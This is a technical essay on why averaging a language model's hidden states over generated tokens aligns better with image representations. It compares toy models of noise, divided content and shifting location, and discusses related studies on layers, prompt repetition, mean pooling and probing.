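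An older experiment gives a reason to be careful on that point. In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted vectors that change with an instruction. For example, two customer messages might make similar requests but express different emotions, and the vectors should reflect whichever the instruction mentions. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 200,000 questions with very short answers, averaging 2.89 words after removing words like "the" and "of". In that model, the state that predicts the first token of the answer did better than the average of the states over the whole answer.

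This single state is at the last position of the prompt, and it worked well because the model had been trained to have its answer ready there. Qwen3-14B instead uses its first tokens to restate the request. How much better an average does than a single position seems to depend on how the model writes, as well as on any general properties of hidden states.

Peng and colleagues also tried averaging without the states that led to words from the instruction, common function words or stock phrases such as "Based on". This improved the results slightly across three models. Equal weighting is therefore not the best rule, but the small gain suggests that a plain average works nearly as well despite a good deal of filler.

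On the image side, the advantage of averaging remained when Wang and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with three other encoders, DINOv3, ViT-MAE and ViT-MSN. Image encoders of this type divide a photograph into patches and compute a vector for each, and the main experiment used the average of DINOv2's patch vectors as the reference. DINOv2 also computes a separate summary vector at an extra position that belongs to no patch. When Wang and colleagues used that vector as the reference instead, the average over tokens still aligned better than any single position. This test addresses the possibility that an average over tokens matches an average over patches simply because both are averages.

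The evidence on length is less consistent. In the 2026 experiments, alignment in the tested models kept improving as the average included more tokens, up to 512. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, the 2025 study that introduced the prompt, continuations of 32 or 64 tokens often did little more than restate the request. Alignment rose up to 256 tokens but could fall again at 512, which Wang and colleagues attributed to text that wandered away from the caption.

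The two studies used similar names for different measurements. The earlier one averaged over all layers as well as all positions and used the neighbour measure, while the later one used the final layer and debiased CKA. Both results could be right if a continuation that drifts off its subject blurs fine distinctions between neighbours but leaves the broad categories intact. In that case, more text might not always help someone who needs the average to separate similar items.

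The wording of the prompt also affects alignment. Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction verbs in the earlier study and found that "describe" could give higher alignment than "imagine". An instruction also worked much better than a statement with similar words, such as "they imagined seeing". The score of 0.41 comes from one model with one prompt, and a better prompt might raise it. The comparison between the average and the single positions is more reliable than the score because it holds the prompt fixed.

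### Averaging over layers

Averaging across positions improves alignment. To check whether averaging always does, Wang and colleagues also tried it across layers. They first averaged over positions within each layer, which gave one vector per layer for every caption, and then averaged those vectors. The result aligned about as well as the best single layer, but no better.

They also ran the mixing test on groups of layers instead of segments of text. The best score was generally not inside the triangle. Later layers dominated, and putting weight on earlier ones did not help. Combining any of the model's vectors therefore does not automatically produce the gain seen from combining positions.

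The structure of the network suggests why layers behave differently. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. If h⁰ is the vector that enters the first layer and d_ℓ is what layer ℓ adds, the state after the last of L layers is

h^L = h⁰ + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_L

Averaging the states after all the layers gives the same sum with different weights, in which d_ℓ is multiplied by (L − ℓ + 1)/L. In a network with four layers, the weights are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average therefore contains the same terms as the last layer's state but gives less weight to those from later layers. The last layer's state can still lose information if a later addition cancels an earlier one. Positions are not related in this way, since the state at position 100 is not the sum of the states at positions 1 to 99.

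The researchers base their own explanation on earlier work on redundancy between layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes networks in which a long run of consecutive layers has nearly the same similarity structure. In those layers, one direction accounts for a large fraction of the variation, and each layer passes it on to the next. In the condition above, this means ρ is close to 1, so a weaker layer can't improve a stronger one. The same study found that each of these layers still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input, so a high similarity score doesn't mean that a layer leaves its input unchanged.

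For generated tokens, alignment increased with depth and peaked in the late layers. This was unexpected, because studies of text that a model only reads usually favour the middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers on a large collection of embedding tasks and found that in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percent. The best layer was often about halfway up.

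Wang and colleagues saw the same preference for intermediate layers when they used the states of the prompt, so the difference isn't caused by their dataset or their score. They don't explain it. A late-layer state may mostly reflect the next word, and averaging over 128 generated positions may cancel much of what is specific to each word while keeping the subject they share. A caption has far fewer positions to average. If so, the best layer should move upwards as the continuation gets longer, which would be easy to test.

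The layer comparison is a less clear-cut control because the earlier study contradicts it. In that study, Wang and colleagues found that the average over all layers often aligned better than any single layer. They suggested that averaging smooths out noise specific to each layer while keeping complementary information, which is very close to what they now propose for positions. The earlier result used mutual nearest neighbours and the later one used debiased CKA, so layers may be redundant in their broad categories and still differ in which items they place next to each other. In the 2026 study, averaging over positions improves both measures, but the evidence that averaging over layers adds nothing comes mainly from debiased CKA.

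## Why averaging helps: less noise, complementary content or a shifting location

An average over positions could align better than any single position because it cancels noise, combines different content from different positions, or always includes the one position that matters, which varies from text to text. Wang and colleagues favour combined content. Three toy models with invented numbers show how much of the evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

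### Three toy models

In the noisy-copies model, all 128 positions hold the same content plus independent noise, h_t = c + e_t. Suppose the content has power 1 and the noise has power 4, where power means average squared length. The content then makes up 20 percent of the power at any one position. Averaging all 128 positions keeps the content the same but divides the noise power by 128, so the content makes up 1/(1 + 4/128), or about 97 percent, of the power in the mean.

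The divided-content model has no noise, but each position holds only one of four attributes of a scene, such as its setting or its main object. Positions 1 to 32 hold one attribute, positions 33 to 64 the next, and so on. Each attribute has its own components of the vector. Reading one fixed position therefore recovers a quarter of the content, while averaging all positions recovers all of it at a quarter of the strength.

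In the shifting-location model, each text has ten positions. One, chosen at random, holds all the content, and the other nine hold unrelated filler of the same power. Any given position holds the content in 10 percent of texts, and both texts in a pair have it there only 1 percent of the time. The mean always includes the content, although nine tenths of its power is filler.

Suppose the reference encoder records the content and nothing else. If noise of power s spreads over the same components as the content, it multiplies the spread of the entries in the similarity matrix K by 1 + s and leaves their covariance with L unchanged, so the debiased CKA is 1/(1 + s). The same reasoning gives the other scores below, which assume a large number of texts:

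| What is read from each text | Noisy copies | Divided content | Shifting location |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at one fixed position | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Mean of one continuation | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean of three separate continuations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All states joined end to end | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Most informative position in each text | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The mean beats the fixed position in all three columns, so the central result of the 2026 study, a score of 0.41 for the mean against 0.29 for the best fixed position, is compatible with all three explanations. The bottom row separates them best, because a single position outperforms the mean only in the shifting-location model.

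### What the noise and shuffling controls rule out

Wang and colleagues tested whether noise reduction could explain their result. They treated token states as noisy samples around an underlying direction and simulated such samples by adding random noise to the averaged states 100 times. When each caption was matched with its own photograph, the averaged states scored higher than the noisy versions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairs. They conclude that reducing the variance of unrelated representations can't explain the benefit of averaging.

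That conclusion is correct, but it concerns an artefact of the score. If the score were higher for smoother vectors regardless of their content, the mean would have kept its advantage with shuffled pairs. Biased CKA has a similar fault. Unlike debiased CKA, it rose when the researchers added noise or shuffled the pairs, although neither step adds meaning.

The noisy-copies model is still viable because it predicts both results. The mean of 128 noisy copies is almost pure content, so adding noise to it lowers the score. With shuffled pairs, the content is unrelated to the reference, so there is no match for noise to weaken. In effect, the researchers simulated noisy copies and confirmed that their centre is better than the copies. This interpretation is an inference from the toy model, not a published finding.

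Shuffling the pairs also lowered the scores of single positions and running averages to the level of unrelated representations. All three toy models predict this too, since none produces agreement without a shared subject.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the 128 token states after the model had computed them, which changed their order but not the vectors themselves. Normally, alignment changes in recognisable phases as Qwen3-14B moves from a preamble to repeating the request, recalling facts and responding to the caption. After the shuffle, these phases vanished. The researchers take this as evidence that the steady rise of the running average depends on token order.

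Shuffling would not change either curve if every position were a noisy copy of the same content, or if the content were equally likely to be at any position. The control therefore counts against the simple versions of both models, and it fits content divided across positions in a typical order. But the noisy-copy model could also fit the result if the copies were noisier in the preamble than in the recall phase, and the shifting-location model could fit if the content appeared late more often than early. Shuffling also cannot show which model explains the final score of 0.41, because the mean of 128 vectors is the same in any order.

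### How large should the gain from mixing be?

The study's argument for complementary content relies mainly on mixtures of text segments, which scored higher than any one segment. But if the three thirds of the continuation were noisy copies of the same information, the best mixture would still combine all three, because each third has its own noise and equal weights cancel the most. The weights of the best mixture therefore can't show whether averaging adds content or reduces noise, so the test has to be how high that mixture scores.

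If the noise has power 4, content makes up about 91 percent of an average over 43 positions and 97 percent of an average over 128. The average over each third should therefore score about 94 percent as high as the full mean, or about 0.39 if the full mean scores 0.41.

These figures probably exaggerate the noise. In the toy model, a single position scores only a fifth as high as the mean, but the best position in the study scored 71 percent as high. Matching that ratio requires noise of power 0.42, and the thirds should then score 0.408 against 0.411 for the full mean. That difference is smaller than the 0.005 that choosing the best of 210 mixtures could add by luck. Scores around 0.33 for the thirds, however, would be hard to explain by independent noise. These calculations also come from the toy model, while Wang and colleagues base their argument on the position of the peak.

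Mixing smaller segments is another way to test these explanations. If the noise is independent and has power 4, mixing three thirds should improve on a single third by 6 percent, mixing three ninths should improve on a single ninth by 17 percent, and mixing three segments of about five tokens should improve on a single such segment by 44 percent. If instead each part of the text has its own subject, large segments should gain a lot from mixing, while small neighbouring ones should gain little because they share a subject.

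The researchers report that, in the finer divisions, early segments contributed unequally to the best mixtures, while the triangles for later segments were flatter. They suggest that this is because some early tokens already align well on their own. Identical noisy copies would give equally flat triangles everywhere, so the later part of a continuation looks more like a set of noisy copies than the earlier part does.

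The assumption that noise is independent across tokens is doubtful. Suppose the noise stays the same for ten tokens and then changes. A continuation of 128 tokens then has about 13 independent noise values, and a third of it has about four. With noise of power 4, the content's share is 76 percent in the full mean and 52 percent in the mean of a third. Mixing would then raise the score by almost half even though every position holds the same content. A large gain would therefore not prove that the content is complementary, although a small gain would be evidence against it.

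Measurements of hidden states suggest that neighbouring positions vary together. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the state at each position onto the states at earlier positions. In the two models they tested, 500 tokens of context explained up to 80 percent of a state's variance. The correlations also differed across the sequence.

They also estimated how many dimensions the states at a given position occupy across many texts. This number rose steadily with position, which they interpret as later states carrying more information. Although both results concern text the models read rather than wrote, they make it unlikely that every generated position holds the same content with fresh noise.

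A weaker version of the noisy-copies model fits better. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the state at position t of text c into four parts:

h_c,t = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_c,t

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos_t is what texts have in common at position t, ctx_c is what the positions of one text have in common, and the residual is the rest. Averaging over positions leaves only μ and ctx_c. In GPT-2, an early language model, the ctx vectors of web texts formed clusters by topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them.

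The average of a text's states thus reflects its topic, as the noisy-copies model requires. But any set of vectors can be split into an average and residuals, so the split doesn't show that the residuals are noise. If the content were divided across positions, each residual would hold the difference between one attribute and the average of all four. If the location shifted, the residual would be large at the position that holds the information.

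### Mixing separate runs and separate regions

Wang and colleagues write in a summary of the study for general readers that the improvement "is not explained by averaging alone". They point to mixtures of separate continuations as well as segments.

In one test, the model continued each caption three times with different random seeds. The states were averaged within each run, and the three averages were then mixed. The best mixture used all three runs and scored higher than any single run. Because the runs use the same prompt, they differ only in the words the model happened to sample and in the states that followed from those words.

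The score's standard deviation across seeds averages only 0.005, so the three corners of the triangle are about equally high. The condition for a weaker source to improve a stronger one, r_2 > ρ r_1, then reduces to ρ < 1. Any difference between the runs, even pure noise, is enough to put the peak inside the triangle. The size of the gain would again be more informative than its existence.

If the noise is independent at each token, averaging across runs should give an increase of only 2 percent, from 0.97 to 0.99, because averaging over 128 tokens within a run has already removed most of the noise. The divided-content model predicts no increase if each run covers all four attributes. A substantial gain would therefore mean that runs differ in some way that averaging within a run does not remove. The runs might hold complementary content, with one dwelling on the history of Poolbeg power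 station and another on its chimneys. Or each run might drift off the subject in its own direction, which would be noise shared by all the tokens in that run. The shifting-location model predicts the largest relative gain, from 0.10 to 0.25, because the content adds up across runs and the filler does not.

The other test used Densely Captioned Images, a dataset that describes separate parts of each photograph. The researchers generated a continuation for each of three regions of an image and mixed the averages. The mixture again aligned better with the whole image than any single region's average did, and they report that the effect was strongest in this test.

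Here the content is divided by design, since one caption might describe a doorway and another the street in front of it. The result shows that an average can combine different content without losing it, as the divided-content model requires. It doesn't show that the content of one continuation of one caption is divided in the same way. If the gain is larger when the content is known to differ than when only the seed differs, the gain probably depends on more than the number of states averaged.

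All of these controls except the region test used the Wikipedia captions, which may be an unusually favourable case. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) applied the same prompt and averaging to six captioned image datasets. Averaging generated tokens tended to help when captions were short, and the Wikipedia set was an outlier on which it worked exceptionally well. For long, detailed captions, averaging the states of the caption itself generally gave better alignment. A short caption leaves more for the model to add, so its continuation can contain more complementary content. Testing the three explanations on detailed captions could give different results.

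### Choosing positions text by text

The most direct way to test for a shifting location is to let the position vary from text to text. This is difficult with an alignment score but possible with a labelled property, and researchers have done it for hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict the facts.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a detector that scores every token of an answer and averages the highest tenth of the scores. During training, it receives only a label for the whole answer, so it must learn which tokens are informative. Its AUROC was between 0.826 and 0.903 on two question-answering datasets and two language models. Using only the last token gave 0.804 to 0.890, about two points lower on average, and using the first token did worse. Choosing tokens for each answer helps, but much less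 than in the toy model, where it raises the score from 0.01 to 1. But the answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the location had little room to shift.

Niu and colleagues did not compare HaMI with a plain average, but Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compare it with averaging in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, using three language models and four question-answering datasets. Their mean-pooling detector converts each token's state into 256 learned features, then averages them over the answer. It had a higher AUROC than the basic version of HaMI in 11 of 12 cases, and in four of six further cases with longer answers. If the evidence were at one position per answer and HaMI could find it, HaMI should have scored higher. The result counts against the shifting-location model, but not conclusively, because HaMI may have failed to find the right token.

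Another detector in their study did better than both. It takes the largest value of each learned feature over the answer, so one feature's value can come from the third token and another's from the fortieth. It beat the mean in all 12 cases, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 points depending on the language model. The difference was larger for long answers from Mistral-Nemo, 0.849 against 0.728, although only 69 of the answers used for training contained hallucinations. This pattern suggests that the evidence is split across several tokens and that the position of each piece varies.

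It matters whether the largest values are taken before or after computing features. When Fujikawa and Sato took them from the raw hidden states, before computing features, the result did worse than averaging in nine of the 12 cases. They suggest that this order loses the relationships between components of the same token's state before the detector can use them. Wang and colleagues also took the largest values from raw states and found that they aligned less well than the mean, so their comparison can't rule out a shifting location.

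Another way to test whether location varies is to join all the states end to end instead of averaging them. The joined vector contains everything in the average and also records where each state was. But the similarity between two joined vectors only matches each position with the same position in the other text, so it misses content that the texts hold at different positions. In the toy model, joining instead of averaging lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.92 when the states are noisy copies of the same content, but by more than two thirds when the location shifts.

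Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, ran this comparison on sentences from novels and their translations, using DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. For each English sentence, they found the most similar other English sentence. They then ranked the Italian sentences by similarity to the first sentence's translation and checked where the second sentence's translation fell. They rescaled the average rank so that 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means chance.

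Vectors built from many tokens predicted the translations better than the last token alone. In deep layers, averaging more tokens kept improving the prediction but concatenating more did not, and the best result came from averages. Acevedo and colleagues attribute this to a sentence and its translation spreading the same meaning over different tokens. Their explanation supports the view that averaging helps because the content's position varies, rather than because it reduces noise across copies of the same content. However, translation changes word order, so the position was bound to vary, and the model was reading these sentences rather than generating them.

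### What one position adds to another

A more precise test asks what position j adds once position i is known. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method for this kind of question. It trains one probe on both vectors and another on the first vector alone, padded with zeros to the same length. For two positions, the quantity of interest would be

Perf([h_i ; h_j]) − Perf([h_i ; 0])

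where Perf is the probe's performance on new data and the semicolon joins two vectors. Simply comparing separate probes on i and j would not be enough. If j performs worse than i, it may still hold something that i lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to layers rather than positions. Ordinary probing of RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions, had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades. Information the network derived from context persisted into much deeper layers.

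When the target is a number rather than a category, the result is easy to interpret. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), conditional probing is then just the gain in R², the fraction of the target's variance that a probe explains, from adding one vector to another. This gives different predictions for the three toy models:

- With noisy copies, n positions explain n/(n + 4) of the content. A second position raises R² from 0.20 to 0.33, any other position would do as well, and the gains shrink steadily.
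- With divided content, a second position adds 0.25 if it holds a new attribute and nothing if it repeats the first one. The gains should depend strongly on which pair of positions the researchers choose.
- With a shifting location, a linear probe gains only 0.01, because it can't tell content from filler. A flexible probe that recognises filler gains 0.10.

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, split what two sources reveal about a target into information unique to either source, information that both share, and joint information that appears only when the two are combined. In their example, the target is three random bits. Source X has the first bit, the second bit and a scrambled version of the third. Source Y has the second bit and the key for unscrambling the third. The first bit is therefore unique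 to X, the second is shared and the third is joint.

The decomposition defines the unique information in X as the smallest value that the conditional information I(A; X | Y) can take while the relation of each source, X and Y, to the target A stays fixed. Two equally noisy copies have the same relation to the target, so neither has any unique information. If the content is a single normally distributed number with variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, one copy gives 0.16 bits and two copies give 0.29. The decomposition counts 0.16 bits as shared and the other 0.13 as joint. Joint information between two positions could therefore come only from the noise reduction that averaging provides. Unique information at both positions would be better evidence that the content is divided between them.

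Halder and colleagues applied the decomposition to written reasoning steps. In three school math problems solved by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, unique information peaked at the step that first contained the final answer. Later steps that repeated or rechecked the calculation were mostly redundant. In one of the problems, joint information dominated at the start, when each step gave part of what was needed. The researchers represented the steps with a separate text encoder and sorted them into ten clusters, so their results describe the text, not the states of the model that wrote it. If hidden states behave similarly, no single toy model describes a whole continuation.

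### Removing content at chosen positions

Removing states from the average would test the three explanations without a probe. If the states are noisy copies, leaving out any 32 of 128 lowers the score only from 0.97 to 0.96. If the content is divided among positions, leaving out the 32 that hold one attribute lowers the score from 1 to 0.87, while leaving out eight from each attribute does not lower it. If the location shifts, leaving out one of the ten positions removes the content completely from a tenth of the texts and slightly improves the average for the rest. The overall score would not show this, so a researcher would have to examine texts separately.

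The closest experiment in this literature, by Halder and colleagues, used 500 simple arithmetic problems with two steps, 3x and 2y, whose sum was the answer. With increasing probability, they added a large random number to one step and left the other step and the answer unchanged. Joint information and the unique information in the corrupted step fell, while the unique information in the intact step rose. The method can thus locate where a number relevant to the answer was lost, at least when the researchers know in advance which step holds it.

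Doing the same with hidden states requires choosing when to remove them. If a state is left out of the average after the model has finished writing, it has still influenced the later states, because those positions used its keys and values. Removing it during generation also changes the later states, and possibly the words the model writes. A drop in the score would then reflect both the loss of that position's content and the loss of whatever the model would have built on it.

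## Prompt tokens and generated tokens compared

The prompt has hidden states too, and reading them takes less compute than first generating 128 tokens. However, Wang and colleagues found that averaging hidden states raises alignment for generated tokens but not for prompt tokens, which they attribute to causal masking. If averaging had helped both equally, the improvement would be a general property of averages and would be weak evidence about generation.

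### Early words without their context

In "Cranes stood around the pond" and "Cranes stood around the skyscraper", the last word determines whether "Cranes" refers to birds or machines. Under causal masking, the state at "Cranes" cannot depend on later tokens, so the model computes the same vector there in both sentences. The states at the next three positions are also the same in both, so only the fifth state can reflect the difference.

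An average therefore makes the sentences look too similar, although one is about wildlife and the other about construction. The two averages have four of their five terms in common. If every state has length 1 and the states of different tokens are perpendicular, the cosine between the averages is 0.8, while the cosine between the two last states is 0.

Last-token reading avoids this problem in principle, but Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, found it fragile. They gave the open model Mistral-7B a sentence and two candidates with similar beginnings, only one of which also matched the sentence's ending. The state at the last token identified the right candidate with high accuracy. It no longer performed well when they added one random token to the end of every sentence, because the last state depends heavily on whichever token comes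 last.

### Repeating the prompt

As a remedy, Springer and colleagues propose writing the sentence twice and averaging only the states of the second copy. The model has already read "pond" when it reaches the second "Cranes", so the state there can reflect the right meaning.

To check that the second copy uses this context, they built sentences with identical first halves and averaged only the states of those first halves. Without repetition, the averages would have been the same for every sentence with the same first half. With repetition, a sentence was typically closer to one whose second half paraphrased its own than to one whose second half meant something else. That difference can only have come from the second halves.

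They then compared the methods on a selection of tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text vectors. The table gives average scores for Mistral-7B without any further training:

| Vector | Sentence given once | Sentence given twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45.88 | 55.07 |
| Last token | 32.52 | 36.60 |

Repetition also raised the mean's average score in two Llama 2 models, although the smaller model's document retrieval score fell from 18.63 to 16.12. The method doubles the text the model has to process.

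Even when the sentence is given only once, the mean scores 13 points higher than the last token. Averaging evidently suffers less from unequal context than last-token reading does from an arbitrary final token. Predicting the next word does not require a summary at the last position, but an instruction or further training can put one there. When Springer and colleagues told Mistral-7B to summarize the sentence in one word and then read the last position, the score was 54.96, almost the same as with repetition, though it depended more on the exact wording of the instruction. After they fine-tuned the model to place similar texts close together, the last token scored slightly higher than the mean, at 63.98 against 62.96 on the full English benchmark.

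The repetition result supports the masking explanation better than it supports the view of Wang and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that different states hold complementary information. Springer and colleagues discard the first copy, so their gain comes from giving each position more context and not from combining two sets of states.

Repeating the prompt improves answers as well as vectors. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) told seven commercial and open models not to reason first, and repeated the whole prompt. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question after the list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain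 did not come from extra positions alone.

When the researchers let the models reason step by step, repeating the prompt made almost no difference, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. Their explanation is that such reasoning often begins by repeating part of the prompt anyway. This matters for the central study because Qwen3-14B also starts by restating the request. Its early generated positions amount to a second copy of the caption, written with the whole caption available. Repetition could therefore explain some of the advantage of generated states.

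The effect doesn't need a complete copy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appended only the prompt tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that the surrounding text is a poor substitute for them. Repeating roughly a fifth of the prompt this way kept most of the benefit of full repetition, with 59.4 percent as many stored keys and values. A model that restates only the main words of a caption may therefore get much of the benefit.

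### When an average keeps the difference between texts

Full context at every position doesn't guarantee a good average, because two texts with very different states can still have the same mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens. They describe each text by the mean of its token states and by their covariance, which records how far and in which directions the states spread around that mean. For a pair of texts, their measure of lost information is

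SOCM = (1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

where d_μ is the distance between the means and d_Σ the distance between the covariances, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The value is high only if the means are close and the spreads differ.

In a small example, three texts have two tokens each, and each token's state has two components. Text A has the states (1, 1) and (1, −1), text B has (1, 0) twice, and text C has (0, 1) twice. A and B have the same mean, (1, 0), so d_μ is 0. Their spreads differ by one standard deviation along one axis, so d_Σ and SOCM are both 0.25. A and C differ in spread by the same amount, but the squared distance between their means is 2. Dividing that by four gives a d_μ of 0.5, and SOCM falls to 0.125 because the means already differ.

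Hara and colleagues computed this for all pairs among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. BERT, an early model that reads text in both directions, averaged 0.396. GTE, a version of BERT trained to place related texts close together, averaged 0.018. Such training lowered the value in seven of eight cases, mainly because the token states within each text moved close to their mean, leaving little spread to lose. Across the 12 models, lower values tended to go with better MTEB performance (rank correlation −0.68).

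This explains how averaging can be harmless, but Wang and colleagues reply that it doesn't explain why alignment rises as the average includes more generated tokens. The scores support them. If all the states of a continuation were close to their mean, any one of them would align nearly as well as the mean does, but the best single position scored 0.29 and the mean scored 0.41. The generated states must therefore differ considerably from one another, and averaging them must do more than preserve what each one already holds.

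### The caption against its continuation

Wang and colleagues compared prompt and generated positions on the Wikipedia captions, using final-layer states from Qwen3-14B. The mean over generated positions had a debiased CKA of 0.410 with the photographs, while the mean over prompt positions had 0.184. The prompt mean did about as well as the best single positions near the end of the prompt. Mixing segments of the continuation produced a peak inside the triangle, but mixing segments of the prompt did not.

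Two features of the prompt probably make the average of its token states less informative. First, every prompt opens with the words "Imagine what it would look like to see", and causal masking makes the states at those words identical for all 1,024 captions. If the captions were equally long, the centring step in CKA would remove most of their contribution. But the shared words make up more of the average when the caption is short, so captions of similar length can look alike whatever they describe. Second, the states at the caption's early words, like the state at "Cranes", lack information from later words. At "Poolbeg", for example, the model has not yet read that the generating station closed down.

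A continuation also has more positions to average than a caption, 128 compared with perhaps ten, but that can't account for the whole difference. If independent noise were four times as strong as the content, averaging ten positions instead of 128 would lower a score of 0.41 only to about 0.30. The best single generated position also scores higher, at 0.291, than the average over the whole prompt.

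Comparing final layers favours the continuation, because prompt states align best in intermediate layers. Using the best layer for the prompt and the best layer for the continuation would probably narrow the gap.

Generation can add relevant information as well as make the prompt's information easier to recover. Wang and colleagues conclude only the second, and they find the result surprising because, in their view, the prompt already contains the relevant information. However, nothing in the caption indicates that Poolbeg is in Dublin or that it burned gas. The model learned this in training and added it while writing. The average over the continuation can thus include new facts, some of which help to place the photograph among others. This would also explain why, in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, generation generally did not help with long, detailed captions.

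### Retrieval, ranking and clustering

Wang and colleagues also compared four vectors in three tests closer to practical uses. For retrieval, they calculated how many of each item's k nearest neighbours the language model and DINOv2 shared. For ranking, they treated DINOv2's ten nearest neighbours as the relevant items and recorded the rank of the first one in the language model's list. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by that rank. For clustering, they sorted the items into 10, 20 and 50 groups, once with each model's vectors, and measured how well the groups matched.

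The last column gives the approximate values that random vectors would produce. In the bottom row, it assumes groups of equal size.

| Measure | Continuation, mean | Caption, mean | Caption, last token | Continuation, last token | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, nearest 1 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Overlap, nearest 5 | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Overlap, nearest 10 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
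| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.342 | 0.263 | 0.210 | 0.113 | 0.046 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 21.0 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 93 |
| Median rank (lower is better) | 7 | 12 | 19 | 39 | 68 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.311 | 0.213 | 0.222 | 0.130 | 0.12 |

The continuation's mean scores best on every measure. The three tests are not fully independent, though, because all of them use DINOv2's similarities between the same photographs as the standard. They show that the advantage doesn't depend on how the comparison is summarized, but not that averaged states would do better in a search engine whose users judge the results. The overlap for the nearest ten should, by definition, equal the neighbour score from the main experiment, but it differs from the 0.154 found there for the same vector. Different preprocessing may explain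 the discrepancy, which makes comparisons within the table safer than comparisons with other scores.

Averaging the caption's tokens works better than using its last token for retrieval and ranking, and slightly worse for clustering. The claim that averaging the prompt brings no gain therefore holds for debiased CKA and for comparisons with the best late positions. But averaging can improve on the last token alone, as it did for Springer and colleagues.

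The last generated token scores lowest on every measure. Its state can draw on the caption and 127 further tokens, yet it matches the photographs less well than a state that had access only to the prompt. In clustering, it is hardly better than chance. If every generation step made the caption's meaning easier to read, this position should have been among the best.

The most likely explanation is that the continuations stop at arbitrary points. The researchers cut each one after 128 tokens, so its last token might be the "Now" of the Poolbeg example, a comma or half of a name. Final-layer states are used to predict the next token, so they differ greatly between these cases for reasons unrelated to the photograph. The caption's last token always completes a description. The cut has the same effect on the continuations as the random token that Springer and colleagues added to their sentences.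 Taking the state at each continuation's last full stop instead of at token 128 would test this explanation.

Whichever explanation is right, the choice of reading rule can reverse the conclusion. The overlap for the nearest ten falls from 0.062 for the caption to 0.029 for the continuation with last tokens, but rises from 0.078 to 0.121 with means. A researcher who used only last tokens might infer that the model retains less information about the caption as it generates text.

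### Representing the response without writing it

The continuation's advantage might come from the generated positions themselves or from the content of the response. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it comes from the content. The method adds ten special tokens to the end of a prompt and trains them, together with two small networks, so that the average of the resulting vectors matches a separate encoder's vector for the response the model would write. The language model itself stays unchanged, and after training it reads the prompt and the special tokens in one pass without generating anything.

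With Qwen3-8B, these vectors scored 61.9 on MTEB. The encoder that supplied the training targets scored 56.8 when applied directly to the input. Information about the likely response is therefore accessible before the model generates any of it, at least with trained tokens to extract it. For many tasks, this information is more useful than information about the input.

Generating a response does not guarantee a better vector. Another method in their comparison has the model generate several hypothetical answers, encodes them and averages the results with the vector for the question. It scored 48.3, well below the score for encoding the input alone. A response can also mean something very different from its prompt, as BehnamGhader and colleagues point out about harmful requests and the refusals they receive. Their vectors represent the refusal, which helps keep dangerous documents out of search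 results. The prompt's own states may be more useful for recognizing harmful requests.

### Drug classes in the prompt

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report a case in which combining prompt positions helps a great deal. They studied two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related biomedical model, OpenBioLLM, using two pairs of drug classes. One pair was adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate a type of receptor, and adrenergic alpha-antagonists, which block it. The other was stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. For each class, the researchers wrote 300 multiple-choice questions that mentioned it at different points, then trained linear probes to distinguish the two classes in a pair.

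Before the first layer, probes on the states of single tokens were 52 to 64 percent accurate, while probes on the sum of the states over the name of the drug class were 100 percent accurate in both models and for both pairs. The gap remained large in later layers. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug class is distributed over its tokens.

The perfect score is not very impressive, because the probe only has to separate two points. Before the first layer, no attention has taken place, so a token's state is just the vector the model stores for that token. As long as the tokenizer splits each phrase the same way every time, the sum over "adrenergic alpha-agonists" is the same vector in all 300 prompts, and so is the sum over "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". A linear probe can always separate two points, and it would do equally well with two meaningless phrases. Probes on single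 tokens fail because the two names share most of their words, and no probe can tell from "adrenergic" which class the prompt goes on to name.

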